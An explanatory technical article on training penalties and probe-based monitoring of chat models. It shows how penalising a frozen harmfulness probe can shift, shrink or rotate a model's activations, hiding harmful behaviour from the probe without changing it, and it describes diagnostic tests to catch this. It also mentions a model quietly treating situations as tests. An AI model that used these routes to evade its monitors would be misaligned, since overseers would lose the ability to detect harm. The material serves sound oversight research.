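# Training Penalties That Move a Network's Computation and Penalties That Change It

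## What a training penalty is and what a monitor reads

A training penalty, or regularizer, is a term or constraint that developers add to a neural network's training to favour networks with certain properties, apart from how well they do the task. Some penalties favour networks that have few connections or divide into separate modules. Others act on activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Developers also fit detectors to activations, and a detector's score can serve as a penalty.

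Consider a chat model that complies with harmful requests, for instance by writing the bomb-making tutorial a user asks for. Its developers fit a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise harmful content. They then train the model further and add a penalty whenever the probe fires. By the end, the probe is silent on requests that used to set it off. (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training of this kind, including runs in which the penalty vanished and the harmful answers continued.)

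The model may have stopped helping with such requests. It may represent the same thing at a layer or along a direction that the probe does not read. Or it may behave as before without the probe detecting it.

A *functional change* means that the model's outputs differ on some inputs, whether or not the training data include them. Better behaviour is a functional change, but the same penalty could also leave the model producing gibberish or giving worse answers to questions nobody tested. *Relocation* means that the model computes exactly the same outputs with a different internal arrangement. *Concealment* means that the monitored behaviour persists while the monitor's reading of it falls.

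Relocation and concealment can overlap, because relocation depends only on the network, while concealment depends on both the network and its monitor. If training leaves every answer unchanged, including the harmful ones, but moves the internal signs of harm to where the probe can't detect them, it has produced both. A network can also rearrange its computation without changing the probe's reading, which is relocation without concealment. If a model rewords its harmful answers and the probe stops detecting the harm, training has changed the model's function as well as concealed its behaviour.

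The penalty falls in every case, so the developers cannot use it to tell what the training changed. They need to know because the right response differs. If the model no longer does the harmful computation, they can treat the lack of warnings as good news. If the model has only moved the computation, the training has achieved nothing, but a new probe fitted to the new activations may detect it again. If they mistake concealment for a real change, they release a model that is as harmful as the original and no longer triggers a warning.

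### How a penalty enters training

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part influences the next. Write θ for all the weights together. The developers choose a loss, a number that is low when the network does what they want, and with a penalty it takes the form

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · R(θ)

Here L_task measures errors on the task, R is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. With λ = 0.1, a change that reduces R by 2 lowers the total loss if it raises the task loss by less than 0.2.

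Gradient descent is the usual way to lower L. At each step a computer works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in every weight, then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the list of those responses and η is the step size. The procedure takes account of the total and its slope, and of nothing else the developers may have had in mind. Suppose some change of weights lowers R and leaves L_task where it is. That change is free. Giving up a harmful behaviour may not be, if the task loss includes examples where the model is supposed to be helpful and the two are hard to separate. So a penalty on a probe's score is a penalty on the score, and the developers have to find out separately what brought it down.

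Chat models usually go through this kind of training after an initial phase of learning to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers by making each word more probable given the words before it. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can add a penalty directly to the loss or subtract it from the reward.

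Developers who want to change one behaviour generally want to leave the others alone, and for that they need to measure how far the new model's outputs have drifted from the old one's. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible next word y the probability p(y) and the new model gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible words. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part. If the original splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two words and the new model splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swap the two models and it is about 0.51, so this is a distance only in a loose sense.

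Developers can use KL divergence to measure functional change or, as a penalty, to discourage it. Either way, it covers only the prompts they compute it on. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applies the KL term to ordinary harmless exchanges, which keeps the model close to the original on those exchanges and leaves it freer to change its answers to harmful requests.

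### Function and layout

A network's *function* is the mapping from every possible input to its output or output probabilities. Its *layout* is how the weights and activations carry out that mapping. Two very different settings of the weights, θ and θ′, can have the same function, meaning that f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x.

Two models compute the same function only if their outputs match on every input, including those outside the test set. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that two models with identical input–output behaviour may rely on radically different computations, one on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. But if the shortcut fails on some input outside the test set, the two models had different functions all along, and the tests were too narrow to show it.

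The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear rule (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. Chat models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues credit this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

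Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and then its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ:

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's original encoding plus everything earlier layers have written into it. Because these contributions add up, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote or write the same information again.

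A *feature* is a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress it. Researchers often look for features as directions. For example, the amount of activation along one direction might track how harmful a text is. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A direction in the residual stream need not line up with any single coordinate, because no operation there treats the coordinates one by one.

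In *superposition*, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to each other. These three interfere, so a reading along one also picks up minus half the strength of each of the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two can be small. Superposition would explain why researchers often find neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but it remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Superposition matters for penalties because suppressing one direction also suppresses whatever overlaps with it.

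A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to perform one task. One much-studied circuit continues repeated text. One attention head records, at each position, which token came just before. Another head uses that record to find where the current token last appeared and raises the probability of the token that followed it. A circuit describes part of a network's layout, so a penalty that makes circuits smaller or easier to trace may leave the network's function unchanged, or it may also remove some of the network's abilities.

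### What a probe computes

To fit a probe, developers run the model on texts that they have labelled harmful or harmless and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the open models used in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, that vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe has one weight for each entry, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Its score is

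s = w · h + b

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Fitting chooses w and b so that harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. A *threshold* then turns the score into a verdict, often by flagging anything above zero. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts and raises more false alarms.

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds little to the cost of running a model because it reads activations the model computes anyway. Checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost.

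The equation s = 0 defines a flat boundary in the space of activations, and the score is the signed distance of h from that boundary, multiplied by the length of w. Tsatsos notes that movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. In a two-dimensional example with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) scores 2 and the probe flags it. Moving from there to (3, 3) keeps the score at 2, because the step is perpendicular to w. Moving from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5) is a step half as long, but it goes directly against w, so the score drops to −0.5 and the probe no longer flags the activation. The score doesn't show whether the model's answer has changed, because that depends on what the later layers do with the new activation.

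A probe also reads from a fixed location. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system for running probes on live models. The system stores each probe with its layer, tensor type and token position, so that the probe reads exactly the activation its developers fitted it to. If training moves a feature to another layer, the probe still reads the old layer.

Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often shortened to AUC), to judge a probe without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged as the threshold is lowered from strict to lax. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

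Suppose three harmful texts score 4, 3 and 1, and three harmless ones score 2, 0 and −1. The harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. If training then lowers all six scores by 5, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a probe with its threshold at zero flags nothing. Developers who noticed the shift could repair the probe by lowering its threshold by 5. A detector can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the threshold that matters. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

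Even a good probe shows only that information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use that information, and that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with its target, such as alarming vocabulary. The chat model may therefore still behave harmfully when a probe detects nothing. A freshly fitted probe may also still find harmfulness in the activations after the behaviour has gone, since a model that has learned to decline harmful requests presumably still has to recognise them.

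### Reading outputs and reading internals

Black-box oversight means reading what the model writes, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. White-box oversight means reading the model's activations, for example with probes or with tools that translate activations into sentences.

Black-box oversight is simpler and needs no access to the network's insides, but a model may not write down everything that shapes its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A tool that puts activations into words turned up signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects what models leave unwritten to matter more as they improve.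 Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop and deploy white-box monitoring.

Relocation matters only to white-box oversight. A black-box monitor reads only the network's outputs, so if those stay the same, its verdicts do too, however much training has rearranged the weights. Training can lower its reading only by changing some outputs, and an overseer could in principle find that change by comparing the text of the two models. A probe reads h, which is part of the layout, so training can lower the probe's reading without changing any output that an overseer could compare.

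## When different weights compute the same function

A network's weights determine its function, but many different weight settings compute the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call such settings observationally equivalent. A *function-preserving transformation*, such as reordering neurons, turns one setting into an equivalent one, moving the computation within the network. To find out what a penalty can do, one can compare its values across equivalent settings, and then compare the lowest value each function allows.

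### Function-preserving transformations

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of 100 neurons has nearly 10^158 orderings. Most penalties have the same value for every ordering, but some modular training methods penalize long connections and swap neurons to shorten them.

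Rescaling matters more for penalties. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a neuron that replaces negative results with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). For any positive c, relu(cz) = c · relu(z). If training multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and offset by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c, its activation becomes c times as large and everything downstream stays the same.

Dinh and colleagues used this fact to challenge a popular explanation, that networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. They showed that rescaling the weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, by a standard measure of curvature, without changing any prediction. We can therefore learn little about the function from a measurement of the weights alone if rescaling can change that measurement at will.

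Networks with spare neurons can compute the same function in even more ways. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can compute anything without affecting the output, and two copies of a neuron can replace the original if their outgoing weights add up to the original's. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that solve XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They built wider networks that compute the same function and compared which inputs produced similar activations. The patterns of similarity could be almost uncorrelated between these networks, yet highly correlated between networks that compute different functions.

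Transformers have similar freedoms, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The one that matters most for probes is a change of basis in the residual stream. Call any matrix that adds to the stream a *write*, including the one that encodes the tokens at the start. Call any matrix that takes its input from the stream a *read*, including the one that produces the final output scores. Choose an invertible matrix A and replace

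W_write → A · W_write

W_read → W_read · A⁻¹

The stream now holds A · h wherever it held h. Each read computes W_read · A⁻¹ · A · h, which is W_read · h, as before.

Real transformers normalise the stream before each read, which narrows the choice of A. RMS normalisation, a common method, divides h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If A stretches some directions more than others, it changes the divisor by a factor that depends on the input, and later weights generally cannot undo this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects h without changing its length, so the divisor stays the same. The gains still obstruct rotations because they scale each coordinate separately, but engineers can remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the weights of the next read.

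Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that, with the gains folded in, any orthogonal A leaves the output unchanged. They used this to compress models, rotating the stream so that its least important directions lined up with coordinates they could delete. Multiplying every write by the same positive number is the one other change that preserves the output, because the normalisation divides that number out.

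*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) examines the case where the gains are left in place. The only available changes of basis are then reorderings of the coordinates with some signs flipped. Sweeney applied random transformations suited to each architecture to seven networks, including Llama-3.1-8B, and the output scores changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. A deliberately unsuitable transformation of GPT-2 changed its output scores by 105.8.

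### The induced cost of a function

The *induced cost* of a function f is the lowest penalty that any weights computing f can reach:

R*(f) = inf { R(θ) : f_θ = f }

Here inf, the infimum, is the largest number that none of the values falls below. Unlike a minimum, it may be a number that the values can approach but never reach. In *Representation Costs in Data Science*, Ongie and Parhi (2026) call this quantity the "representation cost" and define it for any model with adjustable parameters and any non-negative penalty on them.

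Any penalty then splits into two parts:

R(θ) = R*(f_θ) + [ R(θ) − R*(f_θ) ]

The first part depends only on the function. The bracketed part is the current layout's penalty minus the lowest penalty among layouts that compute the same function, and relocation can bring this difference to zero or arbitrarily close to it.

The task loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute. Finding the lowest total loss is therefore the same as considering each function at its cheapest layout and choosing among the functions:

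inf over θ of [ L_task(f_θ) + λ · R(θ) ] = inf over f of [ L_task(f) + λ · R*(f) ]

Suppose the induced cost is the same for every function that training might plausibly choose. The penalty then adds the same constant to every candidate on the right-hand side, so the best function is the one the task loss would have selected without the penalty, and the penalty only relocates the computation.

If R is instead equal for all weights that compute the same function, the bracket is always zero and the penalty acts only on the function. A KL penalty is an example, since it depends only on the network's output probabilities. Most penalties act partly on the function and partly on which weights compute it.

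### Weight decay on one neuron

Take a network with a single neuron, f(x) = a · relu(wx), where a = 1 and w = 4. It returns 4x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. An L2 penalty, or weight decay, adds up the squares of the weights, which gives 1 + 16 = 17.

Any positive a and w whose product is 4 compute the same function. Because (a − w)² cannot be negative, a² + w² is at least 2aw, which is 8 here, and it equals 8 when a = w = 2. Halving the incoming weight from 4 to 2 and doubling the outgoing weight from 1 to 2 reaches this minimum without changing any output. So 9 of the original 17 came from how the weights were split between the two layers, and the remaining 8 is the smallest penalty that any such a and w can have. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, applied the same inequality and rescaling to a whole layer of ReLU neurons. They showed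 that weight decay on both layers amounts to penalising the absolute size of the outgoing weights while capping the length of each neuron's incoming weights at one.

More neurons would not make this function cheaper. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the induced cost of any function of one input, allowing unlimited neurons and leaving their offsets unpenalised:

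max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

They count half the sum of squares, so the penalty of 8 for the function above becomes 4 on their scale. The integral is the total amount by which the slope changes. A function that starts flat, climbs at slope 4 and then levels off changes slope by 4 twice, so its penalty is 8 on their scale, or 16 as a full sum of squares. The penalty on individual weights is therefore a preference for functions whose slope changes little. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) extended the result to several inputs in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*.

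That preference changes which function the network learns. For a positive slope s, the induced penalty in the one-neuron example is 2s. If the task loss is (s − 4)², the total (s − 4)² + 2λs is lowest at s = 4 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the network learns a slope of 3.9 instead of 4.

The same thing happens in transformers. An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that penalising the squares of two factor matrices in effect penalises the trace norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). This penalty favours products with many zero singular values, so the head compares tokens along fewer directions. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that ordinary weight decay significantly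 lowered the rank of the attention products in trained models. They also found that forcing the rank down can hurt a language model's performance, and saw benefits from setting weight decay for attention separately from the rest of the network.

### An activation penalty, alone and with weight decay

If an L1 penalty applies to the neuron's activation instead of its weights, it equals the activation's absolute value. On the input x = 1, the original network's penalty is therefore relu(4) = 4. With w = 0.04 and a = 100, the network still returns 4x for positive inputs, but the penalty falls to 0.04. Shrinking w further and raising a to match brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

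This works for every slope, so the induced penalty is always zero and the activation penalty on its own does not penalize the function. The activations would shrink, but the network's outputs would stay the same.

Weight decay blocks this escape, because a weight of 100 costs 10,000. With the two penalties weighted equally and the function held fixed, the total is

w + w² + 16/w²

which is lowest near w = 1.89 and a = 2.12, where it comes to about 9.94. Weight decay alone would have charged 8. For a slope of 1, the corresponding figures are 2.94 and 2. The activation penalty has therefore added 1.94 to the cost of the steeper function and 0.94 to the cost of the shallower one, and it now pushes the network towards smaller slopes. Whether an activation penalty changes the function can depend on what other penalties accompany it.

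Theiss and colleagues studied related combinations, including one that adds the squared activations to the squared outgoing weights. For plain weight decay on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, they found conditions under which all the layouts of a function with the lowest penalty share the same pattern of similarity between inputs. Neurons that contribute nothing to the output drop out of this pattern, and the others count towards it in proportion to their contribution to the function. A penalty can therefore remove much of the freedom to move a computation without changing the function, provided training reaches a layout with the lowest penalty.

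### Moving activations away from a frozen probe

A *frozen probe* is one that developers fit once and apply unchanged as they train the network further. Its score is s = v · h + b. With v = (2, −1) and b = −1, as in the earlier example, the activation h = (2, 1) scores 2. The penalty here is the average of max(0, s) over a set of harmful texts, so it is zero when the probe flags none of them.

The easiest way to satisfy the penalty in a network with RMS normalisation is to shrink the whole residual stream. Multiplying every write by 0.3 changes the activation to (0.6, 0.3), which scores 1.2 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, so the probe no longer flags it. The normalisation removes the factor before any later layer reads the stream, so the outputs stay the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero). Since b is negative, a small enough factor brings every text in the set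 to a score below zero. Any function the network can compute can therefore be computed with weights that incur no penalty, so by the test above, the penalty acts purely by relocation.

Shrinking keeps the texts in the same order, so the probe's AUROC is unaffected and a new threshold would repair the probe. Developers could also block this route by normalising the activations before the probe reads them. Rotation is harder to deal with. A 90-degree rotation of the stream turns (2, 1) into (−1, 2), which has the same length but scores −2 − 2 − 1 = −5. A stream with thousands of dimensions allows many rotations, and some would line the probe up with a direction in which harmful and harmless texts hardly differ, so its scores would carry almost no information about harm.

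Weight decay penalized relocation for the single neuron, but it doesn't discourage relocation here, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged and shrinking the writes lowers it. A penalty on the distance from the original weights would at least increase with both changes.

A new probe fitted to the rotated activations can still recover the information by using the direction (1, 2) with the same offset, which gives (−1, 2) its original score of 2. In general, the new direction is (A⁻¹)ᵀ · v. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models give identical output scores, and their final activations and output matrices use every available dimension, then an invertible linear map connects the two sets of final activations (plus a constant shift if the output layer has offsets). A refitted linear probe at the final layer can therefore reproduce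 the old probe's scores. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where most of the room for rearrangement is.

In Sweeney's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified sentiment with an accuracy of 0.945 using a small set of extra weights trained for the task. When Sweeney copied those weights unchanged into a relabelled but equivalent model, accuracy was 0.622, compared with 0.525 for that model without them. Accuracy returned to 0.944 when Sweeney relabelled the extra weights in the same way. A frozen probe is like the unchanged copy because it is still tied to the old coordinates.

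A change of layout that conceals a behaviour therefore only moves the computation to where a particular probe doesn't detect it. A different probe may still detect the behaviour in the same network.

A change in the function a model computes can also hide harmful answers from a probe, as when the model rewords them. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so new wording produces different activations even if the weights process text much as before. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of change more likely, because its usual updates change the probability of whole answers without backpropagating the probe's score through the activations.

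### Limits of the test

Induced cost compares the best layouts of different functions, but gradient descent may find the best layout slowly or not at all, as the single neuron shows. With no penalty and very small steps, every step changes a² and w² by the same amount, so their difference stays at 15 and the neuron never rebalances. Zhao and colleagues describe such conserved quantities as a general consequence of function-preserving transformations. Weight decay shrinks the difference, but with λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, halving it takes about 17,000 steps. A short fine-tuning run would therefore leave most of the 9 units of layout cost in place.

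Larger networks also tend to stay near their starting weights during training. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) proves that, if the loss behaves well enough around the starting point, gradient descent reaches nearly the closest optimum to that point. Sweeney compared several language models with further-trained versions and found that between 96.2% and 100% of residual-stream coordinates stayed in the same positions. This makes a large reshuffling of the stream unlikely in ordinary fine-tuning. But those runs were not training against a probe, and evading one may take only a small change in the weights. Shrinking the stream is also a continuous change. As the scaling factor falls from 1 to 0.3, the network's outputs stay the same and the probe penalty decreases. Gradient descent could follow such a path without increasing the task loss.

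Real networks also have only some of the freedoms described here. A neuron that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, allows a change of sign but no rescaling. Many transformers encode word order by rotating queries and keys in separate planes, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that this limits the interchangeable bases for queries and keys to rotations within those planes. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction of the stream, so arbitrary rotations work only after engineers rewrite the model in RMS form. Rescaling the stream by a different factor at each depth would need an extra multiplier on the path between layers, which, according to *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a standard transformer does not have. A penalty that an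 idealised network could satisfy without changing its function may therefore push a real network somewhat towards a different function.

Failing to find a transformation that relocates the computation also doesn't prove that a penalty must have changed the function, because the known transformations may not be the only ones. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under stated conditions, reorderings and sign changes account for all equivalent weights in tanh networks. ReLU networks, however, can have hidden equivalences beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, if a neuron never activates, changing its offset from 0 to −1 leaves its output at zero for every input.

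## How to test whether the function, the layout or the readout changed

Induced cost predicts what a penalty could do to an idealised network. To find out what training did to a real network, researchers compare it before and after. They compare the outputs first, then the activations and what a probe reads from them (its *readout*). Finally, they edit activations to see which ones affect the answer.

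### Comparing outputs

Two models can have the same average score and still compute different functions. Suppose each answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly. If the 100 questions one model misses are all different from the 100 the other misses, they disagree on 200 questions, or 20% of the inputs. If they miss the same 100 questions and give the same wrong answers, they agree on all 1,000.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, separates capability metrics such as accuracy from distance metrics, which compare a compressed model with the original. One distance metric counts flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This metric misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) says a good similarity measure should count those changes as disagreements.

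With longer text, one early difference in wording changes everything after it. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, avoids this by feeding both models the same text and comparing their predictions for the next token at every position. One measure is the share of positions where the most probable token differs. Another is the total variation between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over positions:

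TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, the share of changed top tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was harder to interpret because its relationship to that share varied across models and texts. A small change to a model's scores shifts the gap between its top two tokens in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts KL in proportion to the square of that size. The share of changed tokens therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL, but the multiplier varied fourfold. By Felicio's figures, an average KL of 0.01 could correspond to a change in 1.3% or 5.7% of top tokens.

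These ratios may not carry over from compression to penalties, because a penalty pushes a model's predictions in a chosen direction, while compression disturbs them in no particular direction. Researchers who study penalties should count the changed tokens directly and find out how many changes rounding alone would cause. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two most likely tokens tied exactly at about 1% of positions in a typical case, and even two equivalent networks could break such ties differently.

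Researchers should test prompts from both inside and outside the training data. A penalty aimed at harmful answers might also change the replies to harmless requests that sound alarming. XSTest, a prompt set that Tsatsos used, has matched pairs for checking this, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from one source show no difference, the true rate of difference is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for that source. Showing that two functions are equal everywhere requires stronger evidence, such as a known function-preserving transformation that turns one set of weights into the other.

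Tests of behaviour also need finer labels than "refused" and "did not refuse". In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, and training on 100 removed nearly all refusals. They scored answers to harmful prompts with both a refusal classifier and a safety classifier, which disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of those disagreements, the safety classifier rated the answer safe although it contained no explicit refusal, so a drop in refusals overstates the rise in harmful answers.

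### Frozen and refit probes

If a network's outputs differ after training, its function has changed, but this doesn't show whether a monitor still works. To test the monitor, researchers apply the old probe unchanged (the *frozen probe*) and compare it with a *refit probe*, which they fit from scratch on the trained network. The refit probe isn't used in training, unlike an adaptive probe, which developers refit repeatedly while using its score as a penalty. The frozen probe can still rank inputs correctly after its old threshold has stopped working, so researchers need to check the ranking and the threshold separately.

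| Frozen probe: threshold | Frozen probe: ranking | Refit probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The readout survived, even if the activations moved |
| Fails | Works | Works | The scores shifted or the classes drew closer, and a new threshold may repair the probe |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The information is still there, along a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't find the information at that place |

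A probe can keep working after a model's activations have moved considerably. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to successors that developers had trained from those models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. Some similarity measures, however, miss movement that would break a probe. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes, measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs and compares that pattern between two models. Its standard form ignores rotation and uniform rescaling, so CKA stays at 1, its highest value, even when a 90-degree rotation of the residual stream makes a frozen probe useless.

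The second row of the table, where the threshold fails but the ranking stays intact, is common. In one run described in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, developers penalised a frozen probe's score. The average score fell on both harmful and harmless answers until the harmful ones fell below the threshold, but the two groups stayed separable. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern without penalising any probe. In 72 tests on models fine-tuned with 100 harmful examples, the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but in 49 of those tests it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly at its old threshold. When they reset the threshold on four of the six models using only harmless prompts, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Developers can't rely on this fix because it works only if harmful scores stay well above harmless ones.

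*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives an example of information that stayed while its direction moved. It compares a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version trained on mathematics by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Fresh probes trained on each version distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but their directions were about 64 degrees apart on average. The angle doesn't show how well the original model's probe would perform on the GRPO-trained version, so researchers still have to run it.

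If both probes fail, the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. If the refit probe succeeds, it may be reading something trivial, such as the wording of the prompt. A classifier given only the words of Nabi's questions reached an AUROC of 0.99. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, but by as little as 0.03 on another set. Lee and colleagues found that base models without safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the chat models did. A successful refit probe is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do with a harmful request.

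### Causal tests

A probe may decode information that plays no part in the model's answer. Even a probe that is right whenever the model is wrong doesn't show where the model's computation failed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activation equal Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. It always answers 0, because Z − 2 is always negative. When Z is 1, the model is wrong and a probe on the activation is right. But Z can also be decoded from the score for answer 1, which is −1 when Z is 1 and −2 when Z is 0, so no information about Z was lost between the activation and the output scores.

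Causal tests change an activation and check whether the output changes with it. Ravulapalli and Chadha used prompts that assign tasks to names and then ask for one name's task. They took 271 prompts that the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, had got wrong, and added a direction to its activations that pointed from the wrong answer to the right one. This corrected 241 answers. A direction pointing towards the answer a probe had decoded corrected 174, and a random direction of the same length corrected 21. The random direction is an essential control because any large enough change to the activations will change some answers. Researchers also have to count the correct answers that an edit makes wrong. At an earlier stage of training, the probe-guided edit fixed some errors but lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%.

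These results show that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. Removing the direction tests this more directly, because if the behaviour continues, the model did not depend on it.

*Patching* replaces activations in one model with those from another. Lee and colleagues ran the original model and the harmfully fine-tuned model on the same text. At every step of the answer, they replaced one layer's activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the original. Refusals returned abruptly once the patched layer was deep enough, while activations from a harmless prompt had almost no such effect. The damaged model's later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when given suitable activations. The same test would be useful after training with a penalty. If patching in the original model's activations restores a behaviour that seemed lost, the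 later layers can still produce it.

A failed patch is harder to interpret. If training has rotated the residual stream, activations patched from one model may not work in the other, even when both compute the same function. Researchers then need a map between the two sets of activations, such as the trained bridges that connect sparse and dense models.

### Benign fine-tuning as a baseline

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied these probe comparisons to training that put no penalty on a model's internals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, which came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The five ordinary training sets covered general instructions (two sets), coding instructions, grade-school mathematics and medical questions. Most runs trained a small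 set of added weights for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, and 18 runs updated every weight.

Even so, 84 of the 138 versions complied with at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than the model they came from. The most compliant version answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. After training on one of the general instruction sets, Llama-3.1-8B gave a plan for robbing a bank. It had refused that request before the training, and it still refused after the mathematics training.

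For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then froze them. Since AUROC was already near 1, it left little room to see a change, so they also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before

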